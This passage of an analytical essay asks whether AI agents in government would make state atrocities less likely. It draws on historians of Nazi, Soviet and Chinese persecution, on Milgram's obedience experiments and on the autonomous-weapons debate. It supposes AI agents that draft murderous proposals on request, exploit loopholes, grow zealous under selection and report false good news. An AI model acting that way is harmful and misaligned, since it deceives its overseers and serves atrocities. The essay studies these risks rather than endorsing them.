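Explaining the murder by rival agencies and emergencies can make it seem that nobody in particular was to blame. The historians Ulrich Herbert, Dan Diner and Nicolas Berg have all accused this kind of history of excusing the perpetrators. According to Yad Vashem, Berg wrote that Mommsen himself was unable or unwilling to give up the previous generation's attitudes and had tried to make accomplices look like mere "passive partners". Mommsen was deeply offended and saw this as a settling of scores.

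Mommsen had better replies than that. In 1997 he said that Hitler "did not act by himself" and named people who had pressed for murder: Himmler, Heydrich, Globocnik, Eichmann, and leading generals and diplomats. Mommsen spent much of his career blaming respectable middle-class Germans for bringing Hitler to power and for accepting the persecution. A history that blames only Hitler would excuse far more people than Mommsen's does. He also had a practical reason for studying structures. He thought any ruler can find an ideology to justify violence, so anyone who wants to prevent a recurrence should watch for the breakdown of institutions and the rule of law.

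This answers the moral charge reasonably well. It is less satisfying as history, because people who press for murder have reasons, and Mommsen played down the most obvious one, antisemitism. He argued that Nazi antisemitism hardly differed from that of the late nineteenth century, and that other things must explain the change. But an old prejudice may have very different effects once the people who hold it command police units.

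### Signals and approval from Hitler

Browning concludes that Nazi policy towards the Jews did not change significantly between September 1939 and October 1941 without Hitler's intervention and approval. Hitler made vague remarks, exhortations and prophecies, and others turned these into proposals, which they brought to him. Himmler was the quickest to do this. His May 1940 memorandum on the treatment of the peoples of the East raised the prospect of sending the Jews to Africa, and Hitler called it "very good and correct".

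Browning also found that the major steps coincided with military success:

| Date | Military situation | Step in policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Victory over Poland | Himmler proposes a reservation for Polish Jews near Lublin, and Hitler approves |
| May and June 1940 | Victory over France | Hitler approves Himmler's memorandum and then adopts the Madagascar plan |
| July 1941 | Rapid advance into the Soviet Union | Hitler urges a faster campaign of murder there |
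| September and October 1941 | Capture of Kiev and great encirclements on the way to Moscow | Hitler permits deportations from Germany, and the SS prepares killing centres |

This evidence suggests that Hitler's confidence determined how quickly policy escalated. If Mommsen's loop explained the timing, escalation should have followed failures, when a plan had collapsed and officials needed another. The dates are not quite conclusive, because each victory also brought more Jews under German rule and made the existing plan less workable. But Hitler did not have to accept his subordinates' proposals. In August 1941 he still wanted to wait until after the war to deport Jews from Germany, and the deportations did not go ahead until he changed his mind.

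Longerich's *The Systematic Character of the National Socialist Policy for the Extermination* likewise describes the murders from the spring of 1942 onward as a programme with complex machinery and a division of labour. Browning puts more emphasis on pressure from below. He writes that no leading Nazi could get ahead without appearing to take the "Jewish question" as seriously as Hitler did, so the faithful and the ambitious competed to offer more radical proposals. They valued Hitler's approval because he could withhold it.

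This competition is hard for historians to measure because officials exaggerated their part in it when they could gain by doing so. In April 1942 Harald Turner, the head of the German military administration in Serbia, wrote to Himmler's adjutant that he had had all the available Jewish men shot and had procured a "delousing truck", meaning a gas van, for the women and children. The commander of the Security Police in Belgrade later testified that the head of the Gestapo had simply sent the van, with a cryptic telegram. Browning suspects that Turner was boasting, since his position was under threat and he wanted the adjutant's help. Postwar testimony is also suspect, because by then officials had good reason to say that they had only followed orders.

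### Which unauthorized killings the regime punished

The regime sometimes restrained its enthusiasts, as when Himmler dropped Greiser's plan to kill Poles with tuberculosis. In October 1942 Himmler also ruled on how SS courts should treat men who shot Jews without orders or authority. Those who had acted from purely political motives would go unpunished unless maintaining order required otherwise, while those with selfish, sadistic or sexual motives would be tried, if necessary for murder or manslaughter.

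The following year the supreme court of the SS and police tried Max Täubner, a junior SS officer who, with his men, had murdered thousands of Jews in the occupied Soviet Union without orders. The Holocaust History Project's *The Supreme SS and Police Court summarily states the Nazi policy* gives excerpts from the judgment of 24 May 1943. The judges wrote that Täubner "shall not be punished because of the actions against the Jews as such". They held that he should have known that exterminating Jews was the task of special units, but excused him for thinking that he could take part. They found that he had acted out of "real hatred of the Jews", a motive that Himmler's ruling exempted from punishment.

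The judges condemned the way Täubner had carried out the killings. He had let his men behave like "a savage horde", which they considered unworthy of an SS officer. He had also taken photographs of the killings, had them developed in ordinary shops and shown them to his wife and friends, and the judges considered this a danger to the security of the Reich. They dismissed the cases against his men, including one who had torn small children from their mothers, held them up with his left hand and shot them with his right. The judges called the men's guilt slight because Täubner had given the orders.

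*Unworthy Behavior* (2003), an article on the case, calls it the only known one in which an SS officer was punished for killing Jews, and suggests that Täubner might have continued unimpeded if he and his men had not boasted and sent photographs home. Given what the judges wrote, even "punished for killing Jews" overstates it. An SS man who killed Jews without orders ran very little risk if he did it out of hatred and kept quiet about it. Willikens had told officials in 1934 that they would notice their mistakes soon enough, but nine years later killing Jews without orders was hardly treated as a mistake.

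Other Germans cared more about whether violence had official backing. According to the Nuremberg trial record published by Harvard Law School, the SS officer Franz Six conceded that burning the synagogues in 1938 had been a "shame and a scandal", because nobody had ordered it. He would not say the same of the order to exterminate the Jews, since that came from the head of state. Mommsen observes that Germans who detested the pogrom applauded the next day when the Gestapo imprisoned 20,000 Jews, because this appeared to be legal. An AI agent that never exceeded its orders would have met Six's standard even if it had carried out the order to exterminate the Jews.

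### A Soviet comparison: Order 00447

Comparing Hitler with Stalin, Kershaw argued that Stalinism had no inexorable cumulative radicalization. In his view, Stalin could end a wave of terror as well as begin one. The largest operation of the Great Terror is a useful test of this view because the secret police, the NKVD, carried it out under numerical quotas.

The operation began with Stalin. *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, a study of the NKVD chief Nikolai Ezhov, assumes that Stalin decided on it at a meeting of the party's Central Committee in late June 1937. On 3 July Stalin sent out a directive that divided "returning kulaks [better-off peasants] and criminals" into those to execute and those to send to remote areas. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* reports that Ezhov then held conferences with the regional NKVD leaders and met Stalin fifteen times in under four weeks.

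The result was Order 00447, in which Ezhov (1937, *Operational Order*) set each region a quota of people to shoot and another to imprison for eight to ten years, based on figures from the regional chiefs. Panels of three officials, known as troikas, decided the cases. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD 0rder 00447* (2010) traces the regions' wider influence on the choice of target groups, the size of the first quotas and the extension of the deadline.

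Regional officials then kept asking to sentence more people. On 31 January 1938 the Politburo, the party's highest body, allowed the troikas to continue in some regions and told the rest to finish by 15 February (Bukovsky Archive, 2017). Four days later the party leaders of the Gorky region sent Stalin an encrypted telegram (Bukovsky Archive, *Great Terror in Gorky Region*, 2016). They reported that their troika had sentenced 9,600 people and completed its work, but that the police had discovered more "kulak and White Army elements". They asked to shoot another 3,000 people and send another 2,000 to camps.

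According to The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, the first quotas provided for 75,950 executions and 193,000 sentences to the camps over four months. The operation lasted sixteen months, and the troikas sentenced 767,000 people. The NKVD shot 387,000 of them, about five times the number Moscow had first planned.

The Soviet leadership moved to stop the NKVD's mass operations on 17 November 1938. According to WordDisk's *National operations of the NKVD*, a joint decree of the government and the Central Committee, and an NKVD order that followed it, cancelled most of the operations and suspended death sentences.

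Kershaw was right that Stalin could stop the terror, but while it lasted it grew much as Mommsen describes, with subordinates demanding more and the centre granting it. Regional zeal does not explain all of the 311,000 additional executions, because Moscow approved the higher quotas and could have refused them, and officials had good reason to fear looking lax during a purge.

Hitler could also stop radical policies. He halted the killing programme in the asylums, and his regime reined in the party radicals after the pogrom, but he never tried to stop the murder of the Jews. The contrast with Stalin may therefore have less to do with how the two regimes worked than with what the two men wanted. Mommsen does offer one counterexample, in which Himmler tried to end the killing in late 1944 and Eichmann carried on regardless. But by then the regime was close to collapse, and Hitler's own aims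 had not changed.

### How much worse did subordinates make the persecution?

Premise 1 of the argument about AI agents is that initiative from below made the persecution much worse than orders from above would have. Whether this is true depends on who counts as "below". If the term covers everyone under Hitler, it includes Himmler and his memoranda, and the premise is almost certainly true, because Hitler drafted so little himself. But a state that gave its officials' work to AI agents would be very unlikely to replace someone as senior as Himmler. It would replace office staff and perhaps some regional leaders, like Greiser and Globocnik.

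The evidence supports a weaker premise for officials at those levels. Before the war, mayors and commissioners imposed restrictions that nobody in Berlin had ordered. During the war, men like Greiser asked for permission to kill, and probably got it sooner than the leadership would have thought to offer it. They affected when and where the killing began and how thorough it was. It is much harder to show that without them the regime would have settled for expulsion instead of murder. The systematic killing began in the Soviet Union, and the SS, military and economic planners involved were responding to Hitler, who had called for a "war of destruction" at least four times between February and March 1941.

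A leader whose staff never volunteered anything could also ask them for options. Stalin did something like this when he had regional chiefs supply figures for Order 00447. Replacing eager officials with AI agents would end unsolicited proposals, but the agents might still draft any that the leadership requested.

Mommsen would have thought this verdict too kind to the subordinates. In a passage quoted by Yad Vashem, he argued that Hitler's fanatical aims would not have led to the extermination of the Jews without both the "lust for action" of the strongmen who competed for Hitler's favour and the lesser bureaucracies that worked perfectly "without attention to the purpose". AI agents might well lack the lust for action, but they could form very effective bureaucracies of this kind.

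## Belief, ambition and conformity: why officials did more than they were told

Mommsen's strongmen had a "lust for action", but the phrase doesn't explain why they wanted to act. Premise 2 of the argument about AI agents lists ideology, ambition and rivalry as the reasons. If that list is right, officials who had none of these would have done only what they were told.

Historians can't isolate these motives by experiment, but each one predicts different behavior. If belief drove officials to exceed their orders, those who didn't share the belief should have done only what they were told, and believers should have gone further even when it harmed their own interests. If ambition drove them, they should have shown more initiative where promotion was within reach and changed direction whenever the leader did. Conformity predicts that people do what those around them are doing, so it hardly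 explains why someone would propose a massacre, though it can explain why others would join in.

Most officials had several motives at once, so the most useful cases are those in which the motives pulled in different directions.

### Eichmann: careerist or believer?

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt covered Adolf Eichmann's 1961 trial in Jerusalem for *The New Yorker*. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she called what she saw there "the banality of evil". She wrote that apart from great diligence in advancing himself, Eichmann "had no motives at all", and that he never realized what he was doing (quoted in Lozowick, *Malice in Action*). She told the journalist Joachim Fest in 1964 that she didn't think ideology had played a very large role, according to DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026). If she was right, an Eichmann without ambition would have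 done very little on his own initiative.

Lozowick checked this against the paperwork of Eichmann's office. Nazi government departments usually had a staff of five or six, but Eichmann's had dozens, and the reference codes on their letters often show who drafted them. Heydrich signed the September 1941 decree on how Jews were to wear the yellow star, but the code on it belonged to Friedrich Suhr, one of Eichmann's subordinates. Its long second part restricted where Jews could go and how they could travel. Lozowick doubts that Heydrich gave such details much thought.

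Suhr also found a way to pay for the deportations, which had no budget of their own. Once Jews had been deported, their property passed to the state and the office could not easily obtain it, so he arranged to take the money beforehand. In December 1941 he instructed the regional police offices to make sure that every Jew paid at least a quarter of his assets into a special account. He suggested telling them that the money would cover their transport and provisions.

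An official could have devised this scheme without hating anyone. Suhr had a task, an obstacle and the discretion to find a way around it, and a capable AI agent in the same position might find the same loophole. Some of the office's other conduct is harder to explain this way. Suhr complained to the Foreign Ministry that the Jews of Liechtenstein, whom the Nazis could not reach, had far too easy a life, and it is hard to see how this helped his career. At a meeting in Prague in October 1941, Eichmann raised the option of handing Jews over to two Einsatzgruppen commanders whose units he knew were shooting Jews. Lozowick reads the prevailing mood in the minutes as glee.

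Lozowick sometimes overstates how much the subordinates decided for themselves. In December 1942 two of Eichmann's men drafted a letter to inform Himmler that the deportations would have to pause for a month. Lozowick treats this as their decision, but they were reporting a train shortage that they had no say in. Soldiers needed the trains over Christmas.

Two biographers have also challenged Arendt. David Cesarani argued in 2004 that Eichmann learned to hate Jews during his SS career, rather than starting out as a fanatic, and then chose to act on that hatred. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* draws on Eichmann's conversations with other Nazis in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he said he would have been satisfied if the regime had killed all 10.3 million Jews it had counted. The Jewish Review of Books' *The Banality of Evil* likewise describes the fight against "World Jewry"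 as his reason for living and his testimony in Jerusalem as an artful performance.

Neither set of statements is reliable by itself. Eichmann wanted to look like a clerk when he was on trial for his life in Jerusalem, and like a warrior when he had an admiring audience in Argentina. His actions in late 1944 are better evidence. If Mommsen is right that Eichmann carried on after Himmler tried to end the killing, he was defying his most powerful patron. A man who cared only about advancement would probably have stopped, unless he was counting on another superior's support.

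So Arendt was probably wrong about Eichmann, though other officials may well have fitted her description. Cesarani's account matters most for premise 2, because if Eichmann came to believe in the work because he was doing it and it advanced his career, he might never have believed in it without his ambition.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Eichmann chose to join the SS, whereas most of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 were middle-aged conscripts from Hamburg. Browning studied them in *Ordinary Men* (1992), using interrogations that West German prosecutors conducted in the 1960s. The American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen replied in 1996 with *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, which used largely the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion.

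The battalion's first massacre took place at the Polish village of Józefów on 13 July 1942. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward. Others dropped out or hid once the shooting had begun. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped partway through, while the rest continued until about 1,500 Jews were dead.

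Browning found that over the following months a core of eager killers volunteered for firing squads and for "Jew hunts", the searches for people in hiding. A larger group shot when assigned to but did not look for opportunities to kill. Those who refused or evaded the killing remained a minority of less than 20 percent. He gives no percentage for the eager killers.

Goldhagen argued that since Trapp had allowed the men to refuse, those who shot must have thought it right. In his view, ordinary Germans shared an "eliminationist" antisemitism, and the men's cruelty beyond what their orders required was a sign of it. He set aside their claims of reluctance because suspects in a murder investigation have a strong motive to make them. Browning objected that this rule discards most of the evidence that could count against Goldhagen's thesis. He also pointed to a few men from Luxembourg in the battalion,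 who had not grown up in Germany's political culture but seem to have behaved much like the others, though the witnesses said little about them.

Browning considered conformity the most important explanation. Shooting was horrible work, and a man who refused left it to his comrades, who might despise him for it. Those who refused tended to say they were too weak to kill, which avoided implying that the others were doing wrong.

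Conformity explains the large middle group well, but those men did only what they were assigned to do, so much of the dispute over the battalion concerns men who showed no initiative. Premise 2 is about people who did more than they had to, such as the volunteers. Conformity doesn't explain them, and Goldhagen's account fits them better. An AI agent would not be ashamed to leave the shooting to its comrades, but shame mattered in the battalion only because many of the men were reluctant to shoot.

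### Breton and Wintrobe's entrepreneurs of murder

At his trial Eichmann presented himself as a subordinate who had obeyed orders. According to Wintrobe (1998), in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, prosecutors, judges and scholars struggled with this defence because they shared the theory of bureaucracy behind it, in which superiors command and subordinates obey. Wintrobe and his fellow economist Albert Breton had proposed a different theory. Breton and Wintrobe (1986), in *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited*, treated Nazi officials as competitors who traded with their superiors. The trade works roughly like this:

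1. The superior gives vague orders and leaves the lines of command loose, so several subordinates can claim the same task.
2. They compete by offering "informal services" that no job description requires, such as a new scheme, a shortcut or extra effort.
3. The superior picks the most useful offer and repays it with "informal payments" such as promotion, resources or perks.
4. No court will enforce a bargain like this, so each side has to trust the other to keep it. *Vertical and Horizontal Trust Networks in Bureaucracies* explains that the arrangement depends on such trust between ranks.

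Kershaw saw Hitler's way of ruling as vague, and *A Terrible Efficiency* lists two forms of that vagueness, imprecise orders and loose lines of command, among the signs of bureaucratic competition in the "Final Solution". Nobody in the model needs to hate Jews. If the leader wants them gone and rewards results, ambitious subordinates will supply the ideas, as in Kershaw's indirect sense of working towards the Führer.

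*The bureaucracy of murder* (Mixon, Sawyer and Treviño, 2004) collects cases in which subordinates with the most creative or efficient solutions received dramatic rewards. These cases are consistent with a model in which rewards drove initiative, but they can't establish it. A believer who killed efficiently would also have won promotion, so the reward may have followed the initiative without causing it. To distinguish ambition from belief, one would need to know what officials did when the rewards changed.

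### Competition without adaptation

Volckart (2003) ran a test of this kind in *Bureau Competition and Economic Policies in Nazi Germany, 1933-39*. He restated Wintrobe's idea as a market with a single buyer, Hitler. Government agencies offer him programmes and political support, and in return he gives them rights to control part of the economy or collect money from it. Because the agencies compete and have no other buyer, they should tailor their programmes ever more closely to his wishes and accept less in return.

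Volckart found plenty of competition among the four agencies he examined: the ministry for economic affairs; the ministry for employment; the German Labour Front, which had replaced the trade unions; and the Reich Sustenance Corporation, which organized farmers and food traders. In August 1934 an association of grocers in Chemnitz told its members that two ministers in Berlin were fighting over them and that nobody knew where grocers belonged. A Sustenance Corporation official told representatives of a rival association that he would have them spend a few weeks' holiday in a concentration camp.

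Antisemitism was useful in these fights. In 1936 the Labour Front wanted to run an exchange for estate agents, which the Economics Ministry considered its own responsibility. The Labour Front replied that Jewish agents dominated the large deals in Frankfurt and that its exchange would admit only "Aryans". The ministry chose not to contest this and settled for a seat on the controlling board. In Dresden, meanwhile, the Labour Front was obstructing the local estate agents' organization, arguing that estate agents turned German soil into a commodity. Volckart concludes that the Labour Front's concern for "Aryan" agents was only a pretext for expanding. The rule excluded Jewish agents whether or not its backers believed in it.

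But he did not find that officials adapted. When Hitler turned to economic self-sufficiency in 1936 and put Göring in charge of the Four-Year Plan, Schacht, the economics minister, should have adapted by trying to win back Hitler's favour with an even more radical plan, but he never did. Walther Darré, the minister of agriculture and head of the Sustenance Corporation, lost his influence to a subordinate who cared about productivity, and withdrew further into his ideology of blood and soil.

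Volckart blames the way Hitler rewarded officials and their agencies. Hitler let those who lost out to rivals keep their titles and incomes, so they had little reason to change. He also tended to back whichever agency had most ruthlessly pushed its rivals aside, so agencies worked on taking over each other's responsibilities instead of finding out what he wanted. The public had to support a growing number of agencies as a result.

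Volckart assumes that these four agencies were representative of the regime, but economic policy may be a poor guide to the persecution. Hitler was vague about what he wanted for the economy and changed his mind, while everyone knew roughly what he wanted for the Jews. The heads of these agencies also had positions to fall back on, which junior officials like Suhr did not.

Darré's case complicates the argument that AI agents would slow escalation. He was a committed ideologue, and his beliefs kept him from giving Hitler what Hitler had come to want. Belief can make an official zealous, but also stubborn when the leader changes course. An AI agent without convictions might have abandoned the "blood and soil" ideology immediately.

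### Promotion and famine in China

The best quantitative evidence on ambition comes from other dictatorships. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise China's output rapidly. Local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist and took grain from farmers based on those figures. About 30 million people died in the famine that followed. Some provinces took much more grain than others.

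*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributed the difference to career incentives. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were only alternates. An alternate could hope to become a full member, which brought far greater privileges and power. A full member had little hope of rising further, because the next step was the Politburo, which had only about 20 members. According to a summary quoted in *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011), the Politburo was very hard to enter without having been on the Long March or fought extensively as a guerrilla before 1949. If ambition drove the seizures, alternates should have taken more grain than full members.

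Kung and Chen reported that the ratio of excess procurement was about 3 percent higher in provinces under alternates, which corresponded to about 1.11 additional deaths per thousand people. They calculated that rank alone explained about 17 percent of the excess death rate, so on these figures most of the excess deaths would have occurred whatever the leader's rank.

Even that estimate may be wrong. The editors of the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain misreported model specifications and wrongly calculated indicators "that make the core findings unreliable". The original data are unavailable. Kung (2014) had already returned to the question in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, comparing officials who ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership. Among them, the gap in grain procurement was three times the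 average gap, as expected if the men who had only just missed full membership tried hardest. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so few leaders can have been near the line. Kung also co-wrote the original article, so the second study is not independent confirmation.

### Fear as a motive for zeal

Mao's officials had reason to fear as well as to hope. Shortly before the Great Leap, the party branded nearly half a million people "rightists" and sent them to labour camps and collective farms. Many were government employees, and criticizing the grain policy was a common reason for the label. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) examines whether the officials who survived this purge became more zealous.

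They found the number of purge victims for about 1,400 counties and tracked grain and death rates there from 1954 to 1961. They counted a county as over-extracting if it left people less than 165 kilograms of grain each a year, roughly the subsistence level. Counties with many victims and counties with few had followed similar trends before the purge, but diverged afterwards. Going from 55 victims to 226 raised the probability of over-extraction by 11 percentage points and the death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand.

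The effect on deaths is modest, but it suggests that frightened officials may not stop once they have done enough to be safe, because after a purge of this kind nobody knew how much was enough. Where more people had been purged, officials were more likely to exaggerate harvests, and they exaggerated by more. The state then demanded most of the imaginary surplus. Officials who could not find the grain accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and cut off their rations. The officials had created the emergency with their own false reports, much as in Mommsen's loop.

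Premise 2 should also mention fear. Fear may matter less for Nazi Germany, where an official who hung back usually risked his career prospects rather than his freedom, but it explains much of what the premise attributes to ambition and belief.

### Stalled careers in Argentina

In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel studied who joins a secret police force. Their case was Argentina's Intelligence Battalion 601, which ran the surveillance, kidnapping and murder of alleged subversives between 1975 and 1983. Officers whom the Argentine army repeatedly passed over for promotion had to retire, and an officer's class rank at the military academy strongly predicted how far he would rise. Service in the battalion was grim and good officers had better options, so Scharpf and Gläßel predicted that weak graduates would take the work to rescue their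 careers.

They assembled records of all 4,287 officers who had graduated between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion. An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5 percent chance of serving there if he finished at the top of his class and a 9 percent chance if he finished at the bottom. Members of the battalion stayed in the army 16 months longer and retired at higher ranks than officers of similar class rank from the same cohorts. Among those who joined, the weaker graduates were more likely to start in the department that carried out the kidnappings.

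This is better evidence than the Chinese study of rank, and it supports a limited role for ambition. Even at the bottom of the class, 91 percent of officers never served in the battalion. Infantry officers were more likely to join, as were men who had trained under earlier military governments. Since the infantry attracted many nationalists, belief may have contributed too, but the study has no direct measure of what each officer believed. The records also don't show who exceeded his orders after joining. Volunteering for a murderous unit is close to initiative from below, but a man could volunteer and then do only what he was assigned.

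Gläßel and Scharpf's 2026 book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, extends the argument to Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Gambia. The Hertie School, where Gläßel works, calls the book's central mechanism a "second ladder". A leader who wants a loyal security service sets up a well-funded institution that is easy to enter, and signals that its members will go unpunished. The SS offered something similar. DW quotes Himmler's view that the SS should thin its ranks from time to time, so that the remaining men would "work all the harder", knowing that promotion was not guaranteed.

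One of the book's German cases is Waldemar Klingelhöfer, an opera singer who joined the SS security service in 1935 and later commanded killings near the Eastern Front. Gläßel attributes his conduct to "plain career pressure". But Klingelhöfer had joined an antisemitic association in 1920 and published a book on the supposed influence of Jews and Freemasons in Russia, and according to DW, Heydrich and Himmler personally chose commanders like him. No dataset comparable to Argentina's exists for Nazi Germany. When an organization selects men who are both ambitious and antisemitic, we can't tell from their careers which motive mattered more, and removing one might have changed little because the other would have remained.

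Ambition can also threaten a dictator. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), where Scharpf works, the same career worries also lead officers to overthrow dictators. A ruler who replaced these officers with AI agents would lose some willing torturers and some possible plotters.

### Working toward the experimenter

The psychologist Stanley Milgram gave the best-known account of why people harm others without hating them or profiting from it. In his experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The victim was an actor and the shocks were fake. In an early version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Milgram thought they had entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter and no longer felt responsible.

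In *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), the psychologists Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith borrowed Kershaw's phrase to argue that participants who continued did so because they identified with the experimenter and with science, thought the work worthwhile, and tried to help, not because they had surrendered their judgement. To test this, the researchers described the different versions of Milgram's experiment to social psychologists and students, who rated how far each version would lead people to identify with the experimenter or with the victim. More of Milgram's participants had gone to 450 volts in versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter, and fewer had in versions where they expected more identification with the victim.

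This evidence is indirect, because the raters were judging descriptions decades later. A version that puts the victim in the same room makes him easier to identify with, but it also makes his suffering harder to ignore, and the ratings can't separate the two effects.

Supporters of the new reading also point to the fixed prompts that the experimenter used when someone hesitated. The fourth and last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is the closest to an order. When Jerry Burger partially repeated the experiment in the 2000s, nobody who heard this prompt continued. This may suggest that people would help a scientist but not take orders from one, although the only participants who heard the fourth prompt had already resisted three others and might have refused whatever the experimenter said next.

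The obedience account also has experimental support. In 2016 Emilie Caspar and colleagues had people give one another small electric shocks, sometimes by choice and sometimes on instruction. When following instructions, participants judged the interval between pressing the key and its effect to be longer, which psychologists take as a sign that they felt less responsible for the outcome. Milgram's theory of the agentic state predicts roughly this result. A year later, Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz published an analysis of interviews recorded just after Milgram's sessions. Participants who had continued to the highest shock seldom said they had done so because they identified with science. Many said they had been following instructions or had assumed that the victim was not really being harmed.

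Both accounts probably describe some of the participants, but another of Milgram's versions matters more for premise 2. When he let participants choose the level of shock, nearly all of them kept it low, and only one in 40 went to the maximum. These people had no hatred of the victim and no career at stake, and almost none of them escalated when nobody was urging them on. Reicher and his colleagues may be right that people helped because they identified with the experimenter, but they helped by doing what he asked, and identifying with a scientist for an hour was not enough to produce an official like Greiser.

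### Which motives could be rebuilt?

Premise 2 is mostly right about who took the initiative. Belief and ambition both led officials to do so, though nobody can say in what proportion, because the SS sought men who had both. Conformity mainly produced compliance. Rivalry is better understood as a relation between offices that gives their staff something to be ambitious about. The premise leaves out fear, as well as cases like Suhr's special account, where a task, an obstacle and the freedom to act were enough to produce initiative.

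Some of these motives are feelings, and an AI agent might lack them entirely: hatred of Jews, longing for national rebirth, dread of a labour camp, shame in front of comrades. Without them there would probably have been no complaint about the Jews of Liechtenstein and no volunteers for the "Jew hunts". Eichmann would have stopped when Himmler told him to. (Darré would also have been more useful to Hitler.)

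Ambition is harder to remove because it involves both a wish for a career and an arrangement in which superiors reward whatever pleases them. An AI agent might not have the wish, but a government could keep the arrangement after replacing its staff. It could train its agents on their superiors' approval, or compare several agents and keep the one that got the most done. Himmler thinned the ranks so that anxious men would work harder. Thinning the ranks of AI agents in the same way could produce more zealous conduct even if none of them was anxious, since the agents that had done the most would remain. Researchers would have to study AI agents to find out whether they actually come to seek reward in this way.

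Selecting AI agents by what they report can have the same effect as fear. A Chinese county official over-reported his harvest because he had seen people punished for doubting the policy. If an office shut down every agent that reported bad news, it would be left with agents that reported good news, and their false figures would do the same damage.

Identification most resembles a role, and roles are easy to assign. Milgram's participants took on the role of a scientist's helper within minutes, prompted by a laboratory and an experimenter's grey coat. The operator of an AI agent can describe its role in a few sentences, including whose mission it serves and whether it should take initiative or do only what it is ordered to do. Willikens had to urge officials to work towards the Führer because many of them were still waiting for instructions, and a government that wanted zeal from its AI agents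 could ask for it too.

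## The argument that machines without hatred would commit fewer atrocities

Long before AI agents could work in government ministries, lawyers, roboticists and campaigners were debating autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Much of that debate concerned versions of premises 3 and 5. Some participants expected machines without fear or hatred to kill fewer innocent people, while others worried that such machines would also lack whatever makes some soldiers refuse.

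### Arkin's case for robots

The best-known advocate of such machines is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army partly funded. His paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* begins with the poor record of human soldiers and lists common explanations for war crimes, including revenge after heavy losses, contempt for an enemy known only by insulting names, frustration, and pleasure in the power to kill. Arkin thinks it unreasonable to expect people under that much strain to obey the laws of war strictly, and concludes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain".

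A robot can wait to see whether an approaching figure is armed, since its commander can accept losing it, whereas a soldier may shoot first because waiting could get him killed. A robot would also feel no anger or panic. It need not share the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to an existing belief, which Arkin mentions as a likely cause of the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. And a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

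That last advantage depends on superiors who want to punish crimes. The SS judges who tried Max Täubner knew that he had murdered hundreds of Jews without orders, and they excused the murders.

Arkin compares robots with actual soldiers and doesn't expect the robots to behave perfectly. His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation. He wanted robots to work alongside human soldiers in narrowly defined situations, and he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they met international standards.

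But several of the causes he lists aren't emotions. They include poor training, unclear orders, rapid turnover among commanders, and outside pressure to produce a high body count. A commander under that pressure could loosen the rules about whom a robot may attack, and the body count would rise even though the robot felt no frustration.

### Heller on compassion and judgement

Critics of autonomous weapons often reply that machines lack human judgement and compassion. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered in 2023 that these critics have an idealized human in mind. Heller, a professor of international law who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, collected psychological research on how soldiers and police officers behave under pressure:

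- Researchers put experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and verbal abuse. Their mental performance fell by more than it would have if they had been drunk.
- In a test of whether police officers would shoot armed or surrendering suspects, anxiety almost doubled the share of wrong decisions, to nearly 20 percent.
- Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 percent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
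- Angry American soldiers were more likely than others to kick and hit civilians.

Armies have had little success in training these tendencies away. Heller also thinks compassion matters less than critics suppose. A bombardier at 25,000 feet can't see the people below. Heller also cites an estimate that 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq came from misidentification, which compassion doesn't prevent.

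One objection is that a soldier can refuse an unlawful order. Heller replies that engineers could build a weapon that never attacks anyone it identifies as a civilian, whatever its commander says. In Arkin's design, the robot would store the laws of war in its long-term memory, and changing them would require "special two-key permission". Soldiers can also disobey, but Heller infers from the number of civilians whom armed forces deliberately kill each year that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders.

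This inference is weak, because a count of massacres leaves out the orders that soldiers refused and those that commanders never gave because they expected a refusal. The two keys are a better safeguard, but only against a rogue operator or an officer who has lost his temper. They don't help if massacre is the government's policy, because the government holds both keys. Arkin also assumes that engineers write the rules by hand. Today's AI models acquire most of their behaviour in training, so researchers have to measure whether they refuse an order.

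Most of Heller's evidence also comes from people in or near combat, and much of it concerns mistakes. Friedrich Suhr was safe at a desk and had time to think when he drafted the restrictions that went with the yellow star. Officials like him were mostly not making errors under stress, so a calm machine has much less advantage in an office than on a battlefield. The Norwegian result is closer to the office case because it concerns obedience. A robot that never tired would do no better than the cadets if it carried out the same order.

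### Emotions that restrain

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts that freedom from fear and anger has some value. But its *Making the Case* (2016) objects that machines would also lack emotions that protect people, such as the reluctance to kill that most humans feel.

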